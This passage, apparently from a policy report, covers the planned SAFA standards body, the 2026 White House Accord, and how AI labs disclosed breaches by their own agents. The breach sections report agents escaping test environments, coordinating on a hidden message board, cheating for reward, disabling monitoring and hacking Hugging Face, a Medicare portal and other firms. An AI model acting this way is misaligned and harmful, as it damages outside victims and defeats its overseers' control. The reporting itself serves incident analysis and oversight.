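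If 李's account is right, Meta and Nvidia had great influence over a body they didn't want to join. Although they couldn't stop three willing companies from working together, they could help stop the government from backing the work, and the version that survived was the one Meta could most easily ignore.

### What the planned body would do

The companies provisionally call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, define what developers must do to keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors.

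Developers can currently hire whichever evaluator accepts their terms, and accreditation could help with this. If SAFA accredited only evaluators whose contracts let them publish unfavourable findings, a developer could still hire a more accommodating firm, but it couldn't claim to have had an accredited audit. However, the developers would be founding the body that sets this rule, and they have an interest in keeping it lenient.

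The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's testing centre already does some of this work, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that people in the industry doubt the centre has enough money and expertise. Developers might have to prepare for two similar examinations if SAFA also ran tests, but if it only wrote standards, it would depend on others to check whether anyone met them.

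The choice of leaders also affects how independent SAFA could be. The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's testing centre. The companies had not yet contacted everyone on their list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject well, but METR might seek SAFA's accreditation and OpenAI would have to meet its standards, so SAFA would need rules on when advisers must stand aside.

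An aggregator site claimed in October that SAFA had launched. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have announced a launch, and the better-sourced reports describe a body without settled membership rules or enforcement powers. As of early December 2026, it is safest to treat SAFA as a plan.

### Who would be outside at first

Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside SAFA's first assessments, according to 李. SAFA would define which models count as "frontier", and might include these developers once their models met that definition. It is unclear how SAFA could make an unwilling company submit to an assessment. Brokers can't ignore FINRA, but nothing reported about SAFA would stop Meta from releasing a model without its approval.

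Meta would still cooperate with the other companies if it were left out, because it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and has joined the Forum's agreement on sharing threats and vulnerabilities. It accepts an exchange in which each company decides what to send, but objects to common standards that others could use to judge its models.

Some people in the industry worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, with open-model developers having little say in the standards they would later have to meet. Cost is one reason. A standard that costs $10 million a year to meet would take 0.02% of a company's revenue if that revenue is $50 billion, and 20% if it is $50 million. Customers or insurers might also come to expect SAFA's approval, which would make a voluntary standard hard for a small developer to refuse.

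The content of the standards could also put open models at a disadvantage. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor how people use it and block misuse, but a developer that lets anyone download its model can do neither once the model is running on other people's computers. Almost every open model would therefore fail a standard that gave most weight to monitoring after release, however carefully its developer had tested it. There may be good safety reasons to be stricter with models that nobody can recall, but their developers should be able to argue the point before the standard is final.

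Hassabis's July proposal addressed this objection by giving representatives of open-source developers seats on the board. The September reports on SAFA don't mention such seats. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised a different doubt, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation without solving the problem that caused it.

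### The case that Zuckerberg and Huang make

Zuckerberg wants oversight of AI to be decentralised. According to ETV Bharat, Meta believes that no single private or public body should govern the technology, and that each company should make sure its own products are safe. Huang argues that AI safety is an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, without regulation that could slow innovation. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that at a meeting with King Charles III in September, he made a similar argument against a coordinated pause.

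This position has strengths. A company's own engineers know its models best and can usually fix a fault faster than an outside committee can agree on a diagnosis. A company that is solely responsible for its models also can't use a certificate as an excuse when something goes wrong. If every developer relies on the same test, a mistake in that test can mislead all of them, whereas developers using different methods may catch different faults.

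Both companies also have commercial reasons for their views. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and could lose sales if development slowed, and Meta competes with the three companies that would write the standards. But those three would also benefit commercially from standards that they already meet and their rivals don't.

The main weakness in the argument is that outsiders can't tell whether a company has solved its engineering problems unless someone other than the company checks, and they may be harmed if it hasn't. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, though Hugging Face had no control over how OpenAI contained them. Making a company responsible for its own model does little to protect others unless the company expects consequences for getting it wrong.

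Huang seemed to accept part of this. According to Freedom Bunker, he told the journalist Ezra Klein days after the September meeting that if developers prove unable to build safe models, the answer is to "shut the labs down". Someone would need the authority to decide that a developer had failed and to close it, which is far more than anyone has proposed giving SAFA.

Huang could cite Anthropic as a good example of a company acting alone, since it postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks in November. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he wrote that only a law could ensure widespread compliance and proposed letting a regulator ban the release of models that are too dangerous. A company that slows down by itself can lose ground to rivals that don't, so it has a reason to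 want everyone bound by the same rule.

### What the White House Accord commits companies to

Zuckerberg and Huang signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026, with President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists several executives who attended without signing, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Both companies had signed the EU code.

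The Accord fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
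3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal and the external reviewers, and oversees the fixes.

Before listing these layers, the Accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg and Huang had been defending that principle for weeks. Nobody has reported who wrote the sentence, but it probably made the document easier for them to sign.

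The words "as intended" limit what an auditor has to find out. If a developer designs a monitoring system to check 5% of its AI agents' work, an auditor who confirms that it does so could truthfully report that it operates as intended, even though the other 95% is unmonitored. A conscientious auditor would question the figure, but the Accord does not require this. The auditor's report goes to the company's own board committee, and none of the four layers includes publishing it.

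Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also names no common auditor or testing methodology. Each company chooses its own, so one could hire METR for six months while another hired a consulting firm for a week, and both could claim to have completed the third layer. The Accord does not require companies to tell other developers or the government about incidents.

*Incumbent Advantage*, a critical blog post by AI Central, adds that the Accord contains no deadlines or penalties. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but a company that ignores it breaks no law. The post overstates two other points. It describes the Accord as using "should" throughout, but the Accord also declares that the companies "are committed to doing this". It also treats all six signatories as having spent September demanding binding federal oversight, but Meta and Nvidia had argued against it.

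How much the Accord changes depends on the company. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* concludes that it goes little further than what leading developers had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, had each committed to embedded evaluators more than two weeks earlier. But for a signatory that had never let an independent auditor examine its controls, the third layer could be a substantial change.

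The signatories will also meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". Only weeks after rejecting industry-wide coordination on standards, Zuckerberg described the Accord as a starting point for such standards. The Center for AI Safety suggests the clause on these meetings could matter most if it works as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. That is doubtful, because a voluntary statement can't change competition law, and a lawsuit already accuses four of the signatories of agreeing to slow down their products.

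The Accord allows for turning its four layers into law "over time". AI Central sees this as the main benefit for the signatories, who would have written rules that they already follow and that smaller competitors would have to pay to meet. This objection is stronger against a law covering every developer than against one limited to the most capable models. It also has to be weighed against the drawback of keeping the Accord voluntary, which is that a signatory that stops complying faces no penalty.

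### The deadlines set in December

Trump created a task force to follow up on the Accord. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Its members met representatives of all six signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

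| What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as writing that the meeting "adds heft" to the Accord. It does in one respect, because a company could previously say indefinitely that it was still looking for an auditor, but after 31 December journalists can ask all six companies for a name.

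The deadlines require companies to have a team, an auditor and a committee in place, but do little to ensure that these work well. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, give it no access until the summer and still meet the deadline. The "minimum internal standards" are also vague. The White House statement doesn't specify who sets the minimum, and if each company sets its own, there could be six different ones.

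The companies had only 28 days from the meeting to hire an auditor. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with several evaluators and may be able to count one of them as their auditor. A company with no evaluator would be tempted to choose a firm it already does business with, which would create the same conflict of interest as Accenture's work for Anthropic.

The White House has not explained what would happen to a company that missed a date. The FTC might still provide some indirect enforcement because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that publicly claimed to follow the Accord while ignoring it could face an investigation, and the FTC had already opened an inquiry into several AI developers before the Accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told developers to report incidents and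 warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Accord still lacks the force of law, but refusing to cooperate with the task force could be uncomfortable because the head of the FTC helps lead it.

### Principles without signatures

On 4 December, the day after the Accord meeting, King Charles launched the ten Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. AI companies helped draft the principles, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, published them. The National reports that executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended.

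The Principles address more ambitious subjects than the Accord. They call for international agreement on "red lines" around biological weapons, AI that copies itself without permission and attacks on critical systems. They would reserve decisions to kill or convict someone for humans, and they assign developers and deployers "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". But they include no enforcement or reporting, and the foundation says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

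No company formally signed the Principles. Freedom Bunker relays a BBC report that the companies agreed to them, while royal sources treated the companies' help with the drafting and their attendance as signs of voluntary support. Without signatures, it is hard to tell who has refused. Huang took part in the September discussions but did not attend the launch, which could reflect disagreement or just a scheduling conflict. Meta's refusal of the EU code was much clearer because Meta was missing from the code's list of signatories.

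The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Governments could take some of its wording from the Principles, but they would have to add the duties themselves.

### Depth, breadth and the companies that stay out

The main arrangements differ on almost every term.

| Question | EU code, safety chapter | SAFA, as planned | White House Accord |
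|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered? | Models with systemic risk, including serious incidents | Testing before release, incident reports and auditors' qualifications | Each company's own safety controls |
| Who takes part? | Most large Western developers, including xAI but not Meta | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with Meta probably outside at first | Those four, Meta and Nvidia |
| What access do evaluators get? | The most capable versions, and ones with few safeguards | Undecided | Whatever each company gives its auditor |
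| Who keeps the data? | Developers keep incident records for at least five years | Not reported | No rule |
| Who sees the results? | The AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary | Not reported | A committee of the company's board |
| How can a member leave? | It can stop following the code but not the AI Act | Not reported | At any time, without a legal penalty |

The EU code is the deepest of the three, with specific deadlines and some protection for evaluators who publish, and its signatories include most of the companies that matter. The Accord is broad in a different way, because it includes both of the companies that most clearly opposed common standards, but they seem to have signed only because the text lets each company define its own controls. SAFA could eventually be deeper than the Accord, since its founders are more willing than Meta to accept common standards.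 It would have little effect on companies outside it unless governments or customers required its standards.

Meta's choices show how much a firm's decision to join depends on what happens if it refuses. Having refused the EU code, Meta is still bound by the Act, and the enforcer can inspect its models. Staying out of SAFA would do it very little harm as things stand, and might even help it release models sooner than competitors that submit theirs for testing. It had less to gain from refusing the Accord, which required little and had the president's personal backing.

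The Accord could also make it harder for Meta to refuse the next request. Meta has agreed in writing that an outsider should check its controls and that companies should meet to discuss standards, so it can no longer object to either in principle. The other signatories could use those meetings to propose stricter terms, such as a minimum period of access for auditors or a published summary. But if the signatories decide by consensus, Meta and Nvidia can block each proposal, and the three founders of SAFA would have to pursue the stricter terms on their own.

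## Who was told, and when, after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

By the time six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) had confirmed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' systems. The break-ins happened while the companies were training or testing the models, and none had intended them to attack a real target. These breaches are a good test of voluntary sharing because a company embarrasses itself by reporting one, and the Frontier Model Forum's sharing categories don't clearly cover them.

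### Five breaches and how long the news took

The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and those for Claude from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

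The Anthropic, Meta and Google breaches all involved Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models' hacking abilities. Its test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Griffin and Metz report Meta's account in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, and The Business Times reports Google's in *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

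| Breach | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the victim or government heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 or 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | 10 September | Late September, from the prime minister |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, except for one it couldn't reach | 30 July |
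| Meta and one outside service | Not published | Late July, from Irregular | Not published | 5 August, after a press report |
| Google and three companies | May | Late July, from Irregular | Not published | 18 September, after a press report |

The next table turns these dates into delays. Some are ranges because the companies gave only a month.

| Breach | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice | Discovery to developer's or government's announcement | Event to that announcement |
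|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day at most | 1 day | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 43 to 54 days | 29 to 40 days | 6 to 8 weeks | About 14 weeks |
| Anthropic's earliest case | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 6 days | 91 to 120 days |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | About a week | Unknown |
| Google | 8 to 13 weeks | Unknown | About 7 weeks | 16 to 20 weeks |

Anthropic and Google took a similar amount of time to reveal their breaches, but Anthropic didn't know about its breaches for most of that time and published within a week of finding them. Google knew for about seven weeks and confirmed its breaches only after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

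### How one announcement led to the next

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, went public first. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. The company didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later.

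*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) cites an August talk in which OpenAI explained how it discovered that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask it to cancel some login details, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified all three of its breaches by the next day. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI, Meta and Google about breaches by their models by the end of the month. Within about two weeks, Hugging Face's notice had led to the discovery of breaches by four developers' models.

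Anthropic attributes its review to OpenAI's public disclosure, which is strong evidence for publishing early, even with incomplete facts. It doesn't show that private sharing between developers worked, although OpenAI may also have sent warnings through the Forum that outsiders never saw.

The notifications could have started earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were leaving their test environments. In late May, one internal team saw agents using a hidden message board and reaching the internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the tests continued after an alert in June.

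OpenAI's security team dealt with a related outage on 5 July, but the leaders of that response didn't know how significant the message board was, so OpenAI couldn't have warned other companies properly. If OpenAI had understood and published the May sighting at once, Anthropic might have started its review about eight weeks sooner.

### What caused the delays

Late detection caused most of the delay in Anthropic's case. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed the intrusion either. Searching old records can be expensive. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations so far.

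The Medicare delay is harder to excuse. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. After discovering the breach in August, OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell the Australian government.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before reporting the breach. He apologised and said it was "better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't reported it.

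OpenAI also delivered the news poorly, by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

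The Australian government also wanted to control publication. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything "without mutual agreement". The portal was already offline, so there was less need for a short delay to protect the victim while it fixed the weakness. Staff in the minister's office were also worried about OpenAI announcing the breach first. The government therefore probably caused some of the public's wait, though OpenAI caused most of it.

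Google chose not to publicly disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three other companies. It told the Guardian that disclosure wasn't necessary because the model had done no damage (*Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, The Irish Times, 2026, reprinted from the Guardian). Google says it notified the authorities and made sure all three companies knew. Telling only the companies and the authorities protected the victims but gave other developers no reason to check their own tests.

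OpenAI made a similar choice about a smaller incident, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki site in the spring. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI officials knew about the takeover and decided not to disclose it. The company later said the takeover wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. It acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had reported them.

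None of the developers has publicly blamed a delay on legal caution, but it could still have been a factor, since a company that wants "more facts" may also want its lawyers to review them. Kwon's explanation is plausible, but it can't account for Google's seven-week delay, because Google said nothing needed announcing.

### Whether Irregular's contracts kept the lesson private

Irregular's contracts with its clients aren't public, so outsiders can't check their confidentiality terms. The dates suggest that these terms didn't prevent private warnings. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about the breach by OpenAI's own model, according to a separate post on outside testing (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI wrote that Irregular had also communicated about related incidents involving other developers.

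Anthropic says neither company knew about the internet connection until Anthropic's own review revealed it, so there was apparently no lesson to share before late July. Contracts may still have limited how much detail Irregular could give each client. Irregular has since called for a pre-agreed framework for sharing evidence such as transcripts of a model's actions.

The public waited much longer. On 7 August, Irregular declined to tell Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) whether any other clients had been affected, although it had told Google at least a week earlier.

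Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, later that month. It says the company waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" out of respect for their own processes. Google did not comment publicly until 18 September, although this wording suggests that every affected client already had. The wait is the best evidence that clients' wishes affected what Irregular published, but it could reflect business courtesy as much as a contractual duty.

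Irregular argues that the breaches weren't materially separate incidents because they came from the same fault. Constantin (2026) partly agrees in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, treating the cases more as a failure to manage a supplier than as four developers losing control of their models. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objects that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents one. Both points are right, because developers mainly need to know about the shared fault, while each victim needs to know what happened to its own systems.

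The UK's AI Security Institute handled a comparable problem more openly. In late July it detected models from OpenAI and another developer going beyond the limits of its tests, and it stopped the tests. It told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detection, and published a report that week. The report named the models and gave the number of events and when they were detected, whereas Irregular's account gave no total and no dates for the breaches.

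A testing contract could avoid much of this trouble by requiring the evaluator to warn every client within a day of learning of a fault in a shared test environment, without naming the client that found it. The contract could also let the evaluator publish the number of affected clients after a fixed period. Google could then have kept its name out of the first announcement, and other developers would still have known that the problem went beyond three companies.

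### What OpenAI, METR and Redwood published

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published a separate 91-page analysis the same day. Both reports are unusually detailed for an incident that embarrassed a company.

OpenAI disclosed that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and that agents that couldn't solve a task rarely gave up. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the breach. Another developer could use this finding to check whether impossible tasks push its own agents towards forbidden methods.

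METR and Redwood studied the agents' actions, reasoning and messages. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI, which had requested the analysis, asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period covered the attack itself but not the warning signs in May and June, the security team's response on 5 July, or the period from 14 to 19 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems.

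Because of the narrow dates, readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of why its staff missed the warnings, though METR and Redwood can confirm how the agents behaved during the attack. OpenAI did publish damaging facts about the missed warnings, and the security company CrowdStrike helped check its findings. But an investigator able to interview staff about May and June might have found causes that OpenAI overlooked.

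Anthropic proposed wider access for a review of its own breaches. When it announced the breaches, it was discussing an arrangement for METR to read every transcript and test the models involved. The review was still only planned at the end of August.

### Deadlines set by California, New York and OpenAI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. On 16 September, OpenAI announced its own system for public disclosure, described in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

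| | California | New York | OpenAI's own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report? | A critical safety incident | Much the same as in California | Unintended behaviour that OpenAI decides is worth disclosing |
| Who receives it? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The public |
| What is the deadline? | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 6 business days for simple cases and 12 for minor investigations, with none for complex ones |

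California's reporting triggers are narrow. They cover death or injury after someone steals or alters a model, or after its developer loses control of it. They also cover harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The last trigger is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

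Most of the 2026 breaches probably met none of these conditions, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The Hugging Face breach came closest to meeting them, since the agents used hidden channels to get around OpenAI's controls, but lawyers could dispute whether this showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The Next Web notes that the EU's rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of that breach.

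If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI's notice would have been at least 14 days late under California's 15-day rule and at least 26 days late under a 72-hour rule. Anthropic took about three days after finding its breaches to notify the victims it could reach. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the months before Anthropic found the breaches, so rules on monitoring may matter as much as rules on reporting.

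Neither state law is designed to warn the victim or other developers. California can receive a report on time even if nobody warns a hospital with the same weakness. Separate data breach laws may require a company to notify people whose personal information has leaked, but they wouldn't require it to share what it learned about a faulty test environment.

OpenAI's system informs the public, but OpenAI decides what to publish and has no deadline for its most serious cases. The company said the Hugging Face breach would have been one of these cases, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Because a complex investigation may take months, OpenAI could publish a short first notice within six business days and explain the incident later.

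OpenAI has also asked for a more formal process. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, the company says that the industry has no explicit standard for these disclosures and that it wants to develop objective criteria with other developers and regulators. It was also preparing proposals for reporting incidents to the US government. In October, Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting there. A common rule would disadvantage OpenAI less than voluntary disclosure does now, because its rivals would have to reveal their failures too.

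### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested models, which would violate the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also alleges that its unsafe testing is a "public nuisance", meaning it endangers a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

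IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from any misconduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, a single defendant would owe $200,000. The court could count violations differently and impose a much larger fine, but the ordered changes and lost profits are probably the greater threat to OpenAI.

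CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's response that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified. OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models did and will keep working with Attorney General Bonta's office. Other developers' breaches support OpenAI's claim that the problem is shared, but they don't establish whether its own precautions were adequate or its public statements about them were accurate.

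### Whether fear of lawsuits makes companies share less

Much of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, reports that he also cites OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents could disable the company's monitoring. Another developer's lawyers might reasonably conclude that their client should count fewer incidents and publish less about them.

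But silence can create legal risk too. Bonta accuses OpenAI of both causing the problem and hiding its full extent. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, so OpenAI could hardly have expected to keep it secret. The lawsuit came too late to have caused any of the delays in the table, although fear of such a lawsuit might have contributed to them.

A developer's incentive to disclose a breach depends on how likely the victim is to discover it. Suppose disclosure costs the developer $10 million in legal and other expenses, while hiding the breach costs $50 million if someone finds out. At a 30% chance of discovery, hiding the breach has an expected cost of $15 million, so disclosure is cheaper, but at 10% the expected cost falls to $5 million and hiding is cheaper. A developer that cares only about cost would disclose when the chance is above 20%.

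The 2026 victims often noticed nothing, which suggests that the chance of discovery can be low. Governments could respond by raising penalties for concealment or by protecting companies that report promptly. Protection shouldn't cover the careless testing itself, because a developer could then avoid responsibility for harming a hospital just by reporting it promptly. It could instead stop prosecutors from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts from other records.

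It is too early to know what effect the California lawsuit will have. OpenAI kept publishing after Hugging Face complained to law enforcement and after Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in October. If disclosures fall in 2027, companies may have become afraid to report, or their agents may be causing fewer incidents. Researchers could tell the difference only if they knew how many incidents the companies had recorded internally.

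### A channel between the United States and China

An agent could also break into another country's systems without its developer's government knowing. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

The two governments describe the dialogue differently. The United States said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This suggests China hadn't fully adopted the American description, though the difference needn't affect how officials pass on a warning.

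The two governments planned another exchange by November, but it isn't clear whether that exchange took place or whether either side has used the channel to report an incident. The channel's usefulness would depend on details such as which incidents qualify, how quickly a government must report one, and whether the other government may warn its own companies. Both countries have incidents they could report, since the Chinese developer Moonshot AI has also disclosed one.

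The channel also depends on what companies tell their own governments. Suppose an American developer's agent enters a Chinese ministry's website. If the developer waits 29 days to tell the US government, and the news takes another nine days to reach senior officials, as it did in Australia, the Chinese government will hear on day 38 at the earliest. China's security services might find the intrusion well before then and have to guess whether it was an accident or an attack. Hugging Face was in a similar position for several days in July and went to the police.

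## Incident sharing in aviation and cybersecurity

Airlines and computer security teams have shared reports of failures for decades, so their rules for sharing have a much longer record than any AI developer's. One of the oldest schemes is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and other aviation workers confidentially report mistakes and hazards.

### Why pilots report to NASA

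On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

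The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It recognised that its power to fine pilots and suspend their licences would discourage people from reporting, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts. It therefore asked NASA, which researches aviation but can't punish pilots, to receive the reports, and NASA began doing so in April 1976.

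The FAA helps pay for NASA's reporting system and has a seat on its advisory committee, so NASA isn't entirely separate from the regulator. But the FAA gave up access to the raw reports. Under the rules in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it won't ask NASA for them and NASA won't hand them over.

### How a report becomes an alert

Suppose a captain taxiing at Los Angeles in heavy rain turns towards a closed stretch of pavement because she can't see the X painted on it. She describes the mistake on a NASA form. Only the strip at the top, which holds her name and contact details, is meant to identify her.

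Two analysts with aviation experience read the report within five working days. They check whether it describes a crime or an accident, because NASA passes reports of either to the authorities with the names attached. The captain's report describes neither, so it stays confidential, and an analyst may phone her to clear up a detail.

The analysts then de-identify the report. NASA's *Supporting Statement* explains that they remove anything that could directly or indirectly reveal who sent it. This covers more than the captain's name, because "the captain of the 06:10 to Boise" would identify her just as well. NASA returns the strip to her as proof that she reported, keeps no copy, and destroys the original report after processing it. After that, NASA can't ask her another question or check her account against the flight's records.

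The description of the faded X remains after all this, and NASA can send it as an alert to whoever is able to fix the problem. NASA cannot order a repair, but in 2023 an airport representative replied to a real notice about markings at Los Angeles that the airport would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge (NASA, *ASRS Program Briefing*). NASA also publishes selected de-identified reports in a searchable public database online.

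### What a report does and doesn't protect

The FAA can't use a report to NASA as evidence against a pilot, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. It can still act on evidence from elsewhere, such as a controller who saw the captain's wrong turn. In that case the FAA may record that she broke a rule, but it will neither fine her nor suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
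- It involved no crime or accident, and didn't show that she lacked the competence or qualifications to fly.
- The FAA hasn't found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She sent her report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

"Inadvertent" is the hardest of these to apply. According to Rotor & Wing International, a 1982 appeals court ruling, *Ferguson v. NTSB*, has long been the standard. Under that ruling, an act is inadvertent if it doesn't result from a purposeful choice. A pilot who mishears an altitude is probably covered, while one who skips a checklist to save time probably isn't, even if she didn't mean to break a rule.

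The protection is much narrower than immunity because it covers only honest mistakes by people with a clean recent record, and the FAA can still prove the facts by other means.

### Over 10,000 reports a month

NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, compared with about 400 in the system's early days. It has collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. February 2026 was a quieter month, with 8,846 reports and 36 alerts, about one alert for every 246 reports. Reports that don't lead to their own alert can still be useful, since several can describe the same event and many describe a personal error that nobody else needs to fix. But analysts can't study every report closely. In an old InvestigateWest article, the system's director said that staff fully processed only about 20% of reports.

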